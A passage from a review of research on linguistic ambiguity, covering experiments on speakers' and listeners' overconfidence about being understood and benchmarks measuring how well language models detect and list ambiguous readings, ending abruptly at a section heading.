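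Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked people to say ambiguous sentences and judge whether their listener had understood. Forty pairs of speakers and listeners took part, mostly undergraduates at the University of Chicago. Twelve sentences had an ambiguous structure, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", and four had an ambiguous word, such as "The typist tried to read the letter without her glasses". For each sentence, the experimenters told the speaker which meaning to convey and, according to the essay *Illusion of Transparency*, showed them a picture of it. The listener then chose a meaning. The student newspaper, the Chicago Maroon, reported that speakers turned away after each sentence so they couldn't read the listener's face.

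Speakers thought their listeners had understood them 72% of the time, but the actual figure was only 61%. Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) report in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* that 80% of speakers overestimated how often they were understood. Schonwlad reports in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* that the speakers did this even though they knew every sentence was ambiguous. Keysar expects people to do worse in everyday conversation, where nobody warns them about ambiguity.

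The averages conceal larger errors on individual sentences. When a listener misunderstood, the speaker thought they had understood in 46% of cases. When a listener understood, the speaker wrongly expected a misunderstanding in only 12% of cases. (Both news reports describe the 46% as the error rate among sentences that speakers thought had got across, but that doesn't fit the other figures. The error rate among those sentences works out at about 25%.)

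Speakers predicted 54% of the misunderstandings, and wrongly predicted one in 12% of the cases where the listener understood, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. They had some idea which sentences would fail, perhaps because they knew when they had to convey the less obvious meaning. Their error was mainly that they were too reluctant to expect failure. Keysar's advice to "anticipate miscommunication" is aimed at this reluctance, although a warning that the sentences were ambiguous had not been enough to remove it. Listeners were just as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood.

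Keysar and Henly also told 37 other people the intended meanings and played them recordings of the speakers. These overhearers estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly below the true figure. Since they knew the intended meanings just as the speakers did, that knowledge cannot fully explain the speakers' overconfidence. Keysar and Henly suggest that the effort of speaking leaves people less able to judge how they sound. Speakers also know which pauses and stresses they used to mark the meaning, and may overrate how much these help. Keysar compares this to people who think a lottery ticket is more likely to win if they picked the numbers themselves.

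Speakers overestimated their success more often when the structure of a sentence was ambiguous than when a word was. Henly's explanation is that people realise tone of voice can't distinguish a letter of the alphabet from a letter in the post. A pause can help to show who has the gun, and listeners did understand the ambiguous structures better than the ambiguous words, but speakers expected pauses to help more than they did. Prideaux and Baker's students, who were looking for ambiguity as they read, also missed it more often in structures than in words. Structural ambiguity may therefore be riskier than word ambiguity for writers as well as readers.

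One weakness of the experiment is that speakers had to say the sentences exactly as written. They might have avoided such sentences if they could have chosen their own words. Keysar and Henly think this unlikely, and expect people to be even more overconfident about their own sentences.

### Listeners who feel sure

In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (Lau et al., 2022), 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers sat back to back. One person in each pair read out 12 phrases, each with four possible intentions. For example, "What have you been up to?" could express suspicion of an affair, suspicion of a planned surprise, anger that the other person was half an hour late, or ordinary curiosity. The researchers picked one intention at random, and the speaker tried to convey it by voice alone. They later played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese but could read the phrases and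 the four intentions in English. Random guesses would have been correct 25% of the time.

| Listeners | Correct answers | Speakers' estimate | Listeners' own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Mandarin speakers | 44% | 70% | 85% |
| Americans who knew no Chinese | 35% | 50% | 65% |

Listeners overestimated their understanding even more than speakers did. In the Mandarin pairs, both people thought the message had got across 61% of the time, so neither had any reason to go back over the phrase. They were wrong in 48% of those cases.

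These figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary ambiguous sentences. "What have you been up to?" is the same question in all four cases, and only the speaker's reason for asking it differs. Bob Ladd, commenting on *Illusions of understanding*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, pointed out that the listeners had only tone of voice, speed and similar cues to judge by. In real life, someone who has just arrived half an hour late can usually guess why the other person is asking.

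The listeners' confidence seems more relevant to instructions than the size of the speakers' error. Ren and colleagues used the same kind of task to test whether partial familiarity with a language makes people overconfident. Italians heard either Spanish or a dialect of Chinese from northern Jiangsu, with an Italian translation of each phrase on the screen. Native Mandarin speakers were also tested. Both groups overestimated their understanding more with the more familiar language, which was Spanish for the Italians and the Jiangsu dialect for the Mandarin speakers. Ren and colleagues observe that listeners who overestimate their understanding may seem to have understood, so the speaker gets no opportunity to clarify.

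### Two kinds of bat

Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers (2005), in *How do speakers avoid ambiguous linguistic expressions?*, had speakers describe, in their own words, an object such as a bat (the flying mammal) shown among other objects. Some displays also included a baseball bat, so the word "bat" fitted both. Others included a larger flying bat instead, so the listener needed to know which animal the speaker meant.

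Speakers almost always avoided confusion between the two animals, but they avoided confusion with the baseball bat only some of the time. They did no better when they were about to describe the baseball bat as well. But once they had used an ambiguous word for one object, they consistently avoided reusing it for the other.

Ferreira (2006), in *Avoid Ambiguity! (If You Can)*, explains this by the fact that people decide what they want to convey before they look for words. Two flying bats of different sizes are similar as ideas, so a speaker can see before choosing any words that the size matters. An animal and a piece of sports equipment become confusable only when the speaker gets to the word "bat", after the planning that might have prevented the ambiguity. To catch the problem before speaking, the speaker has to check the planned words as a listener would. Speakers evidently do this sometimes.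 After they have said "bat" once, the word already has a meaning in the conversation, which may be why they notice when they are about to give it another.

If Ferreira is right, a manager with two sales reports on her desk will probably say which one she wants. She is less likely to notice that "next Friday" can mean two different dates, because she has only one of them in mind.

Even when editing written sentences, which they can reread and revise, people seem little more likely to add clarifying words to ambiguous sentences than to clear ones. Ferreira asked 40 people to rewrite 24 sentences with or without a few optional words, such as "that was", depending on which version would be "easier to understand". "The team defeated in the Super Bowl vowed revenge the next season" is briefly misleading, because "the team defeated" sounds as if the team won. "The team beaten in the Super Bowl"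 can't mislead in this way, so the editors should have used "that was" more often with "defeated" than with "beaten". They used it in 59.0% of the ambiguous sentences and 55.3% of the clear ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. With another 48 people and slightly altered sentences, the figures were 61.1% and 60.7%.

Readers did find the fragments ambiguous. When Ferreira asked 40 other people to complete fragments like "The team defeated...", they treated the team as the winner, or chose the equivalent reading of other fragments, 63% of the time. The editors used the optional words slightly more often after phrases like "the winning team" than after phrases like "the losing team" (63.2% against 58.5%). This may mean they paid some attention to what was plausible in the world, but the difference was only marginally significant.

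An editor could reasonably have left these sentences alone, though, because each has only one possible meaning by the end and at worst delays the reader briefly. Writers may pay more attention to lasting ambiguities. Ferreira cites a study of published English in which Elsness found that writers used "that" more often in sentences like "The newspaper reported yesterday the politician had lied". Without "that", a reader can't tell whether the report or the lie happened yesterday. Elsness found no such tendency in sentences that were only briefly ambiguous. Ferreira notes that the difference might have another cause, since a word like "yesterday" in that position could itself prompt writers to add "that".

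### A division of labour

People misunderstand each other less often than these results might suggest. Ferreira later proposed that speakers and listeners divide the labour. Speakers use the words that come to mind most easily, which keeps speech fast, and listeners use context and general knowledge to work out the intended meaning. This is usually efficient, because checking every sentence for other readings would take effort even when listeners would have understood anyway.

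Clark and Murphy (1982) argue in *Audience design in meaning and reference* that speakers tailor what they say to their listeners' knowledge and beliefs, and that listeners rely on this. Often a listener can arrive at a single interpretation only by assuming that the speaker chose the words to make that possible.

The two accounts disagree about how much speakers do to make themselves clear, but listeners may make Clark and Murphy's assumption even when the speaker has done very little. The manager trusts her colleague to work out which Friday she means, so she doesn't check that she has been clear. He assumes she would have given the date if there was any room for doubt, so he settles on the first Friday that occurs to him without asking her.

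### Speakers who do choose clearer words

Speakers did better in experiments by Snedeker and Trueswell, where people gave each other instructions such as "tap the frog with the flower", in which the flower may be what you tap with or something the frog is holding. Speakers used pauses and stress to make the meaning clear, but only when the objects in front of them supported both readings. Ferreira, summarizing the study, adds that they did so only if they were aware of the ambiguity. The difficulty seems to have been noticing the ambiguity, since speakers who noticed it knew how to make their meaning clear.

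In *Do Speakers Avoid Ambiguities During Dialogue?* (Haywood, Pickering and Branigan, 2005), people took turns giving and following instructions to move objects around a grid. "Put the penguin in the cup on the plate" could mean that the penguin is in the cup and should go on the plate, or that it should go into the cup, which is on the plate. Adding "that's" before one of the phrases makes the instruction clear. Speakers were more likely to add it when the objects on the grid made both meanings possible. They also tended to copy the grammatical form their partner had just used, which suggests that ease of speaking still influenced them.

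Haywood and colleagues note that earlier experiments had not made people swap roles at every turn. Someone who has just had to work out an ambiguous instruction may find it easier to anticipate the same trouble for their partner. But Kraljic and Brennan also had speakers give listeners instructions like "put the dog in the basket on the star", and found that speakers did not add more extra words when the display was ambiguous. Speakers seem to word ambiguous instructions more clearly in at least some conditions, but not reliably.

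The most favourable figures come from Ferrell and Rohde's *Seeing the moose with binoculars* (2026). Their 80 participants listened to a one-minute story containing four or five ambiguities, such as "Zainab saw the moose with binoculars". They then saw a cartoon showing the right meaning, for instance a moose wearing binoculars, and retold the story to someone who had not seen the cartoon. Nobody told them to be clear. They avoided the ambiguity in 73.9% of 245 retellings of the ambiguous passages.

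| Type | Example | Avoided | Estimated odds of avoiding it (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | "She had a spider on her hat", after a sentence about two women | 80.3% | 4.82 (2.62 to 9.73) |
| Attachment | "Zainab saw the moose with binoculars" | 78.8% | 3.05 (1.90 to 5.11) |
| Lexical | "The hospital has been sued by six foot doctors" | 70.6% | 0.62 (0.30 to 1.22) |
| Scope | "Every hiker sees a moose" | 61.7% | 1.61 (0.96 to 2.74) |

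Odds of 1 mean that speakers were as likely to keep an ambiguity as to avoid it. The odds for pronouns and attachment are clearly above 1, while those for scope and lexical ambiguity are not statistically distinguishable from 1. The lexical odds of 0.62 are puzzling because the raw rate of 70.6% corresponds to odds of 2.4. Ferrell and Rohde do not explain the gap, though their statistical model may have adjusted for differences between speakers or stories. The lexical result is therefore weak evidence either way.

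### How much did the cartoon help?

The cartoon made the task realistic in one respect, since it let these speakers know what they meant, as speakers normally do. Keysar and Henly's speakers also had pictures and were still overconfident, so a picture of the intended meaning doesn't by itself make people good judges of their own clarity.

But Ferrell and Rohde's participants heard the ambiguous sentence before they saw the cartoon. Someone who had imagined Zainab looking through binoculars, and then saw a moose wearing them, had just discovered the ambiguity by misunderstanding the sentence. An ordinary speaker starts with the intended meaning, so isn't surprised in this way. The researchers showed half the participants the more expected meaning of each sentence and half the less expected one. If surprise explains the high rates, speakers who saw the less expected meaning should have reworded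 much more often. The reported rates combine the two groups, so we can't tell whether they did.

The cartoon may also have changed what people described. Someone who remembers a picture of a moose with binoculars round its neck may well say "the moose was wearing binoculars" because that is what they saw. The listener gets a clear sentence even though the speaker never thought about a second meaning. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how often people reword similar sentences that were clear to begin with, but Ferrell and Rohde report no such comparison. They measured the rates against a chance level of 50%, and there is no particular reason to expect a speaker who ignores ambiguity to keep it exactly half the time.

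The study is therefore good evidence that people often end up with clear wording when they retell a story they have both heard and seen, but weaker evidence that they notice ambiguity. These speakers still kept about a quarter of the ambiguities, or roughly one per telling for a story with four.

### Instructions in writing

Lau and colleagues describe earlier work by Kruger and colleagues in which people who wrote sarcastic e-mails were overconfident that readers would detect the sarcasm. Writing has no tone of voice, so speakers' overconfidence probably doesn't come only from overrating their pauses and stresses. The writers apparently "heard" the sarcasm in their own sentences, and the manager may similarly hear a stress in her instruction that isn't on the page.

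Misunderstandings are also harder to correct in writing. Ferrell and Rohde speculate that their speakers left some ambiguities because a confused listener can say so. Someone who writes an instruction and goes home may learn of the problem only when the wrong work arrives. The reader could send a question back, but only if they have doubts, and the listeners in these experiments had too few. Instructions to language models carry the same risk, since models often answer ambiguous requests without asking about them.

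Even face-to-face communication between professionals can fail without either side noticing. Lau and colleagues cite a study of hospital interns handing over their patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern did not pick out the information that the departing intern considered most important, yet both thought the handover had gone well. Ambiguity may not have been the cause, but the interns had every opportunity to ask each other questions.

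Questions can also lead to misunderstandings. Lau and colleagues describe a man named Y. Bassok who rang a travel agent to reserve a ticket. She asked for his first initial and last name, and he began with "Y". She heard "why" and explained that she needed the information for the reservation. He realised her mistake, told her that Y was his initial, and spelled out his surname. She apparently heard the last two letters as "OK", because the ticket she sent was made out to Y. Bass.

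A writer can check whether an instruction is clear by asking someone else to read it. Keysar and Henly's overhearers knew the intended meaning but had not spoken the sentences, and on average they did not overestimate how many listeners understood. A colleague who knows what the writer means may be similarly realistic, although we can't tell from the overhearers' average whether they could pick out the sentences that listeners misunderstood. It is probably better to choose a colleague who doesn't know the meaning, and to ask what they would do rather than whether the instruction is clear. If they name the wrong Friday, the writer has found the ambiguity, but if they name the right one, they may just happen to read the phrase as the writer does. Asking them how others would read it would not help much, since studies of contract terms have found that people tend to overestimate how many others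 share their reading. The writer learns more by asking several people separately, as Chantree did with phrases from software documents.

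## How well models recognise ambiguity when asked

Researchers have used several question formats to ask language models whether an instruction is ambiguous, and the models' scores depend heavily on the format.

The simplest way to test whether a model recognises ambiguity is to ask a yes-or-no question about whether a sentence is ambiguous. The answer is easy to mark, but a model can correctly answer "yes" without having found either meaning. Asking the model to list the readings is more demanding, and someone must then decide whether each one is real. A third method can avoid mentioning ambiguity. The experimenter asks what follows from a sentence and treats the sentence as ambiguous if more than one answer is right.

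In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used the third method to build AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 pairs of English sentences, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. In an ordinary entailment test, the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral), and only one answer counts as correct. In AmbiEnt, a pair can have more than one correct answer. Such pairs are ambiguous, and they make up 35.2% of the set.

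### One item from AmbiEnt

In one pair, the premise is that it is currently March and a couple "plan to schedule their wedding for next December". The hypothesis is "They plan to schedule for next year." The premise entails the hypothesis if "next December" means December of the following year, and contradicts it if the phrase means the coming December. The correct answer is the set {entailment, contradiction}, and AmbiEnt supplies a reworded premise for each reading.

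Nine crowdworkers could each choose only one answer for the original pair. Three chose entailment, four contradiction and two neutral. When the premise said "for December next year", all nine chose entailment, and when it said "for the coming December", all nine chose contradiction. Their disagreement had come from how they read the original phrase. Across the ambiguous pairs, agreement rose from 0.12 to 0.67 once the wording was clear, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

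This method counts only ambiguities that change an answer, so it leaves out many readings that grammar allows but nobody would act on. But the answer key still comes from experts who were searching for ambiguity. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote most of the pairs, and 37 linguistics students labelled them. Some of the researchers then checked the labels and could add readings the students had missed.

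### What GPT-4 could do in 2023

Liu and colleagues told models that a pair contained an ambiguity, showed them four worked examples, and asked for the readings. Crowdworkers then judged 50 answers from each model. They accepted 32% of GPT-4's answers, 18% of ChatGPT's and none of those from Google's FLAN-T5. By the same standard, they accepted 89.7% of the readings in AmbiEnt.

The gap between GPT-4's 32% and the crowdworkers' 89.7% can be hard to interpret as a gap between models and people. With only 50 items, GPT-4's true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 46% from sampling error alone. More importantly, the crowdworkers only had to recognise readings that someone else had written, while GPT-4 had to produce them. Prideaux and Baker's students found it very difficult to write down the two meanings themselves.

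GPT-4 also took a recognition test, in which it marked statements about each sentence and one of its readings as true or false. For example, it is true that an ambiguous sentence "may mean" one of its readings, but false that it "can only mean" that reading. GPT-4 was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it agreed that the sentence may mean either one, that it can only mean the first, and that it can only mean the second, which suggests that it tends to agree with statements regardless of their content.

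The crowdworkers did much better on a similar task. They accepted 96.7% of the true readings and 46.7% of the distractors, which were the original sentences machine-translated into Yorùbá and back. This gives a d′ of about 1.9. Their real ability was probably higher, because some back-translations kept the original meaning and accepting those was not a mistake.

A further test measured processing instead of judgement. For each clear version *d* of an ambiguous sentence *a*, the researchers had the model write 100 continuations *c*, and averaged

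log P(*c* | *d*) − log P(*c* | *a*)

A small average means that the model treats the continuations of that reading as likely after the ambiguous sentence. The model passed an item if every true reading had a smaller average than a distractor with one noun changed. FLAN-T5 passed 81% of the items, against 33% by chance, so its probabilities usually allowed for both readings, even though the crowdworkers had accepted none of its written answers. GPT-4 could not be tested this way because its maker did not release the probabilities.

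The 2023 scores are out of date, but reruns of AmbiEnt have mostly used older models too. *Correct-Detect* (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B whether a premise was ambiguous, and the models detected between 0% and 21% of the ambiguous ones. They generally answered as if they had been given an ordinary entailment question. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) also uses AmbiEnt, but to check estimates of a model's uncertainty rather than to ask the model for a judgement.

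### The right verdict without the second meaning

GPT-4 and three other models did far better on 30 sentences that linguists wrote for the test. In a 2025 revision of *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) asked the models whether each sentence was syntactically ambiguous and, if so, to draw a tree diagram of each reading. All four models answered "yes" almost every time. But every sentence was ambiguous, so the test doesn't measure how often the models would wrongly call an unambiguous sentence ambiguous.

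The diagrams show that a model can correctly call a sentence ambiguous without finding both meanings. For example, "Eliza wanted her cast out" can mean that Eliza wanted a woman expelled or that she wanted a plaster cast removed. GPT-4 called the sentence ambiguous, but both readings it offered involved someone being thrown out. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that works through a problem before answering, found the plaster cast reading. Graders accepted o1's diagrams for 63% of the sentences, compared with 33% or less for each of the other models. These figures may understate how often the models found both meanings, because drawing a correct diagram also takes skill in linguistic notation.

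### Small changes to a telescope

A fair yes-or-no test needs clear sentences that look like the ambiguous ones. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) produced them by making small changes to 40 ambiguous sentences. The resulting dataset, AmbAdv, has 1,529 sentences, 671 of them ambiguous.

| Change | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | The man saw the woman with the telescope | Ambiguous |
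| Word order | The woman saw the man with the telescope | Ambiguous |
| Synonym | The man saw the woman with the binoculars | Ambiguous |
| Random word | The man saw the woman with the book | Clear |
| Rhyming word | The man saw the woman with the gyroscope | Clear |

The researchers tested four small open models (versions of Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma) with eight differently worded prompts. On sentences with ambiguous structures, such as those in the table, accuracy ranged from 36% for Mistral to 53% for Gemma.

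Gemma came first only because it answered "yes" to almost everything. By the labelling rule in the table, about 51% of the structural sentences are ambiguous, as are about 27% of the sentences that test words and sounds. Always answering "yes" would therefore score about 51% on structures and 27% on words and sounds combined. Gemma scored 53% on structures, 27% on words and 25% on sounds, so it showed almost no ability to tell ambiguous sentences from clear ones.

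Mistral's 36% is worse than chance, which suggests that its answers followed some rule that conflicts with the labels, possibly a different definition of ambiguity. "The man saw the woman with the book" has two grammatical structures, and the researchers labelled it clear only because nobody sees with a book. A model that judged by grammar alone would be marked wrong on every such sentence. Consistent with this, most of the models had the most trouble with random and rhyming words. However, people had little difficulty applying the researchers' standard. Three annotators who labelled half the sentences agreed closely with one another (0.91 on a scale like the one above).

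Given a sentence with a synonym in place of "telescope", some models explained the original sentence instead. The original is a textbook example that probably appeared many times in their training data.

### Hits and false alarms in Chinese

The fullest evidence on false alarms comes from studies of Chinese. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, collected 900 ambiguous sentences in context, with rewritten versions that each had one meaning. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, built CHA-Gen, a set of 5,712 short phrases and sentences based on 18 structures that can be ambiguous. One of its phrases, "small pet store", is also ambiguous in English, where it can mean a small shop or a shop for small pets. They also used CHAmbi, an earlier set of longer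 sentences, mostly from the internet.

Both groups report overall scores instead of hit and false alarm rates, but the rates can be worked out. In the scores of Wu and colleagues, about a third of the test sentences appear to be ambiguous, and recall for the language models appears to be an average over the ambiguous and clear sentences. If *H* is the hit rate, *F* the false alarm rate, *A* the accuracy and *R* the average recall, then

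*A* = *H*/3 + 2(1 − *F*)/3 and *R* = (*H* + 1 − *F*)/2

and therefore

*H* = 4*R* − 3*A* and *F* = 1 + 2*R* − 3*A*

For DeepSeek-R1, *A* is 0.656 and *R* is 0.635, so it flagged about 57% of the ambiguous sentences and 30% of the clear ones. A similar calculation gives the rates for Mo and colleagues. Two pairs of rates fit Gemma 3 27B's scores. The table uses the pair in which the model favours "yes", which matches its family's reported bias towards one answer.

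| Test | Model | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 30% | 66% | 0.7 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3 235B | 85% | 77% | 44% | 0.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 16% | 12% | 64% | 0.2 |
| CHA-Gen | Qwen2.5 14B | 39% | 20% | 63% | 0.6 |
| CHA-Gen | Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 82% | 50% | 0.6 |
| CHAmbi | Qwen2.5 14B | 26% | 29% | 56% | −0.1 |

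Accuracy is misleading here. On the first test, Qwen3 4B's accuracy was 20 points higher than Qwen3 235B's even though its d′ was slightly lower, but only because it usually answered "no" and most of the sentences were clear. On CHA-Gen, Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 3 27B were about equally good at telling ambiguous phrases from clear ones, even though one flagged 93% of the ambiguous phrases and the other 39%. Changing either model's threshold for calling a phrase ambiguous would make its answers much more like the other's.

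On CHAmbi, Qwen2.5 14B flagged clear sentences as ambiguous slightly more often than it flagged ambiguous ones, so a different threshold would not help. Its ability to detect ambiguity in short phrases with a few fixed structures did not carry over to longer sentences.

Annotators supplied the answers in all three sets, and Wu and colleagues stress that their scores measure agreement with annotators, not absolute truth. The table has no human row because nobody gave the same yes-or-no test to a separate group of readers. Laursen's readers had a d′ of at least about 0.9, but they were judging very different paragraphs.

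One way to reduce bias is to show a model two sentences and ask which is more ambiguous, since it cannot call both ambiguous. Research on DUST, a set of sentences Wildenburg built, led Mo and colleagues to this method. DUST pairs underspecified sentences with more specific ones and sorts them by what is left open, such as scope, attachment or missing information. Wildenburg found that some models could recognise underspecification to some extent, but that this ability did not correlate with some common measures of language model quality.

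Mo and colleagues showed the models each pair of sentences in both orders, so a tendency to pick the first or second sentence could not raise a model's score. On CHA-Gen, the 12 models chose correctly 51% to 56% of the time. Many tended strongly to answer "1", which pulls a score towards 50% and may hide some ability. Newer and larger models were not consistently better.

### Seeing two readings and answering "no"

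A model can partly succeed at the task and still give a wrong answer. When Mo and colleagues asked models to reason before answering, most gave more balanced answers. Qwen3 32B's reasoning showed several kinds of error, including missing the second meaning and confusing ambiguity with vagueness, as when it treated a sentence as ambiguous on the grounds that people might interpret "scientific evidence" differently.

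In other cases the model found both meanings and then rejected one. A Chinese phrase about damaged machinery can mean "all the damaged machinery" or "the completely damaged machinery". The model listed both, judged the first more natural, and answered that the phrase was unambiguous. It had recognised the second reading by the definition used here, but it failed the test. Norvig's point that people may notice a second reading and still prefer the first applies equally to models.

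Wu and colleagues found that models also had trouble listing meanings. DeepSeek-R1 did best, but gave only about 40% of the meanings on the annotators' lists. Telling it that the sentence was ambiguous made almost no difference. No model produced a complete list, which suggests that the marking, done by another language model, may have been very strict.

Adding examples to the prompt helped far more. Wu and colleagues retrieved labelled sentences similar to the one being judged, and with these in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's F1 score rose from 63% to 87%. F1 combines precision and recall, and was averaged here over the ambiguous and clear sentences. An older and much smaller language model scored 92% after training on labelled sentences. The models may have learned what ambiguity is, or they may have learned how these annotators word and label their sentences, and the scores don't distinguish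 between the two.

### What a probe finds inside a model

To look for information that a model's answers don't reflect, researchers often use a linear probe, a simple kind of diagnostic classifier. They run labelled sentences through the model and record its internal state as a long list of numbers, *z*. They then train the probe to predict the label from a weighted sum of these numbers:

probability of "ambiguous" = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*)

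Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The language model does not change. If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, the model's internal states for ambiguous and clear sentences differ in a way that a weighted sum can detect.

Karamolegkou and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3 and Gemma. From the fifth layer on, probes that used the model's internal state at the last noun or the final punctuation mark were right at least 90% of the time, far more often than the models' own answers.

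That comparison favours the probes, which were trained and tested on 142 variants of a single sentence, the one about the telescope. A probe may succeed just by separating words for things people look through, such as "binoculars", from words like "book" and "gyroscope". Probes at the first noun and verb were right 60–70% of the time, even though these models process text from left to right and had not yet reached the last noun. Something else must explain those scores, perhaps other changes to the sentence or unequal numbers of ambiguous and clear sentences.

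As with Wildenburg's classifiers, even a probe without these problems would not show that the model uses the information. The probe has its own weights, trained to extract the label from the model's internal state, and the model may have no mechanism that extracts it in the same way.

To find out whether a model uses its internal information about ambiguity, researchers have to change its internal state and see whether its behaviour changes. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) did this with three small open models in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*. Their probes separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91–97% accuracy, which corresponds to a d′ of roughly 2.6 to 3.8. A single internal value, out of thousands in a model, could carry much of the signal. When the researchers adjusted a small set of these values, the models shifted from answering directly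 towards asking for clarification or declining to answer.

This is much better evidence that the internal signal affects behaviour, but it is still uncertain what the signal represents. Most of these questions lacked a detail such as a time or place, so they were underspecified rather than ambiguous, and a probe might partly detect whether a date was present. The researchers also found the signal by comparing clear questions with ones that a model had declined to answer or asked about, so it may represent a readiness to hold back as much as a recognition that something is missing.

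### Two translations, each certain

Translation offers another view of what a model does with an ambiguity, because a translator usually has to choose. Mo and colleagues had models translate each Chinese phrase into English 50 times, grouped the translations by meaning, and calculated how widely they were spread:

entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of translations with meaning *i*. If all 50 translations have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. In every model, ambiguous phrases had a higher average entropy than clear ones.

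The difference was larger in base models, which have only learned to predict text, than in the same models after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. For Qwen2.5 7B, the averages were 1.61 for ambiguous phrases and 1.31 for clear ones before tuning, and 0.44 and 0.38 after. The base model's translations of clear phrases also varied widely, so ambiguity did not cause most of the variation.

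One Chinese phrase can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The base version of Qwen2.5 7B gave the first meaning 40% of the time and the second 42%. After tuning, it gave the first every time, while the tuned version of Qwen2.5 14B gave the second every time. A check for signs of doubt in either tuned model would find none, even though the two models chose different meanings.

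### Uncertainty about the next word is something else

Machine learning researchers also call a context ambiguous when several next words are likely, even if the words so far have only one meaning. After "the cat sat on the", for example, the next word could be "mat", "floor" or "couch". Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) use the term this way in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, and note that this goes beyond its linguistic sense. They show that the more evenly probability is spread over the possible next words, the harder it is for a model to learn the right probabilities.

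Suppose that *k* next words are equally likely in each context. Learning this is like learning *k* associations instead of one. If the model represents a context with *h* numbers and has a vocabulary of *d* words, the number of contexts that its final layer can store is roughly proportional to

*hd* / *k*

A layer that can store 1,000 contexts with one continuation each could store about 250 contexts with four continuations each. Even an ideal model needs *h* to be at least 2*k* to represent every possible set of *k* words exactly.

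Learning is also slower, because each of the *k* correct words appears in only one in *k* examples. Early in training, the error falls at a rate proportional to 1/*k*. Each example also shows only one correct word, which pushes the model towards that word and away from the others. This leaves some error that further training does not remove. This remaining error is zero when *k* is 1, and grows with *k* towards a fixed limit. Zucchet and colleagues derived these results for a simplified final layer, then found signs of the same effects in language models trained on real text.

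The results might help explain why a model gives too little weight to a less common reading, since two readings usually allow more varied continuations than one. But they don't measure whether a model recognises that a sentence has two meanings, because a model can be unsure of the next word when a sentence is clear and nearly certain of it when the sentence is ambiguous. After "We saw a man with a", for instance, a model may be unsure which object comes next. Once it has seen "telescope", it may confidently predict a full stop without settling who had the telescope.

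Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, trained small models from scratch on recipes and children's stories. They merged pairs of unrelated words into one invented word, so that "structalade", for example, replaced both "structure" and "marmalade". This made the language more ambiguous, but the models predicted the next word better overall because there were fewer words to choose from. The models still did worse on passages that contained merged words than on other passages.

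When a sentence made clear which of a word's two unrelated meanings applied, the models' internal states shifted towards that meaning, mainly in the middle layers. The states did not shift this way for merged words with similar meanings, such as "papango" for papaya and mango. The models apparently treated these words as having one general meaning.

Regneri and colleagues also found that the entropy of some weights in the middle layers, which are numbers the model learns in training, rose as they added merged words. Higher entropy here means that the weights vary in more independent directions, and does not measure uncertainty about any particular sentence. The increase was significant for the recipes but not for the stories, and the researchers call the finding preliminary. It is a clue to where models handle words with several meanings, but little evidence of whether models can report those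 meanings.

### Models from late 2025 and 2026

Some older failures have largely disappeared. In 2023, GPT-4 usually could not explain an ambiguity even when told there was one. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) tested models on business tasks that each contained three planted ambiguities, and asked them to identify exactly three types. About 88% of the types GPT-5.1 named were correct, compared with about 92% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and about 96% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

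These scores overstate how well the models recognise ambiguity, because the models were given the number of ambiguities to find and never had to decide whether a text was clear. The types came from a scheme with four dimensions. If each dimension counted as one type, picking three at random would be right 75% of the time.

Giving every reading in a usable form remained difficult. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), in a version updated with GPT-5.4, reports results on Ambrosia, a set of questions that models must turn into database queries, with a separate query for each reading of an ambiguous question. GPT-5.4 covered all the readings for 8.4% of the ambiguous questions with little reasoning, and for 16.0% with a lot. These figures don't measure how often the model recognised ambiguity, because it could find every reading and still fail by writing a faulty query for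 one of them.

The false alarms in the Chinese tests and Gemma's tendency to answer "yes" come from open models that are smaller or older than the leading models of December 2026, so these results are poor evidence of what the leading models do now. Measuring that would require giving the leading models matched ambiguous and clear sentences, without saying how many are ambiguous, and reporting how often they call each kind ambiguous.

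A model that does well on such a test might still not mention an ambiguity while doing other tasks. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models that recognise ambiguous questions rarely ask about them. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tended to answer ambiguous requests straight away when nobody had told them to look for ambiguity.

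## People and models tested on the same ambiguous sentences

Only a few experiments have given people and models the same ambiguous sentences, which is necessary to find out whether both overlook the same ambiguities. Most used GPT-4o or other models from 2024, and most asked which meaning the reader preferred, not whether the reader had noticed both.

### Different rates and different items

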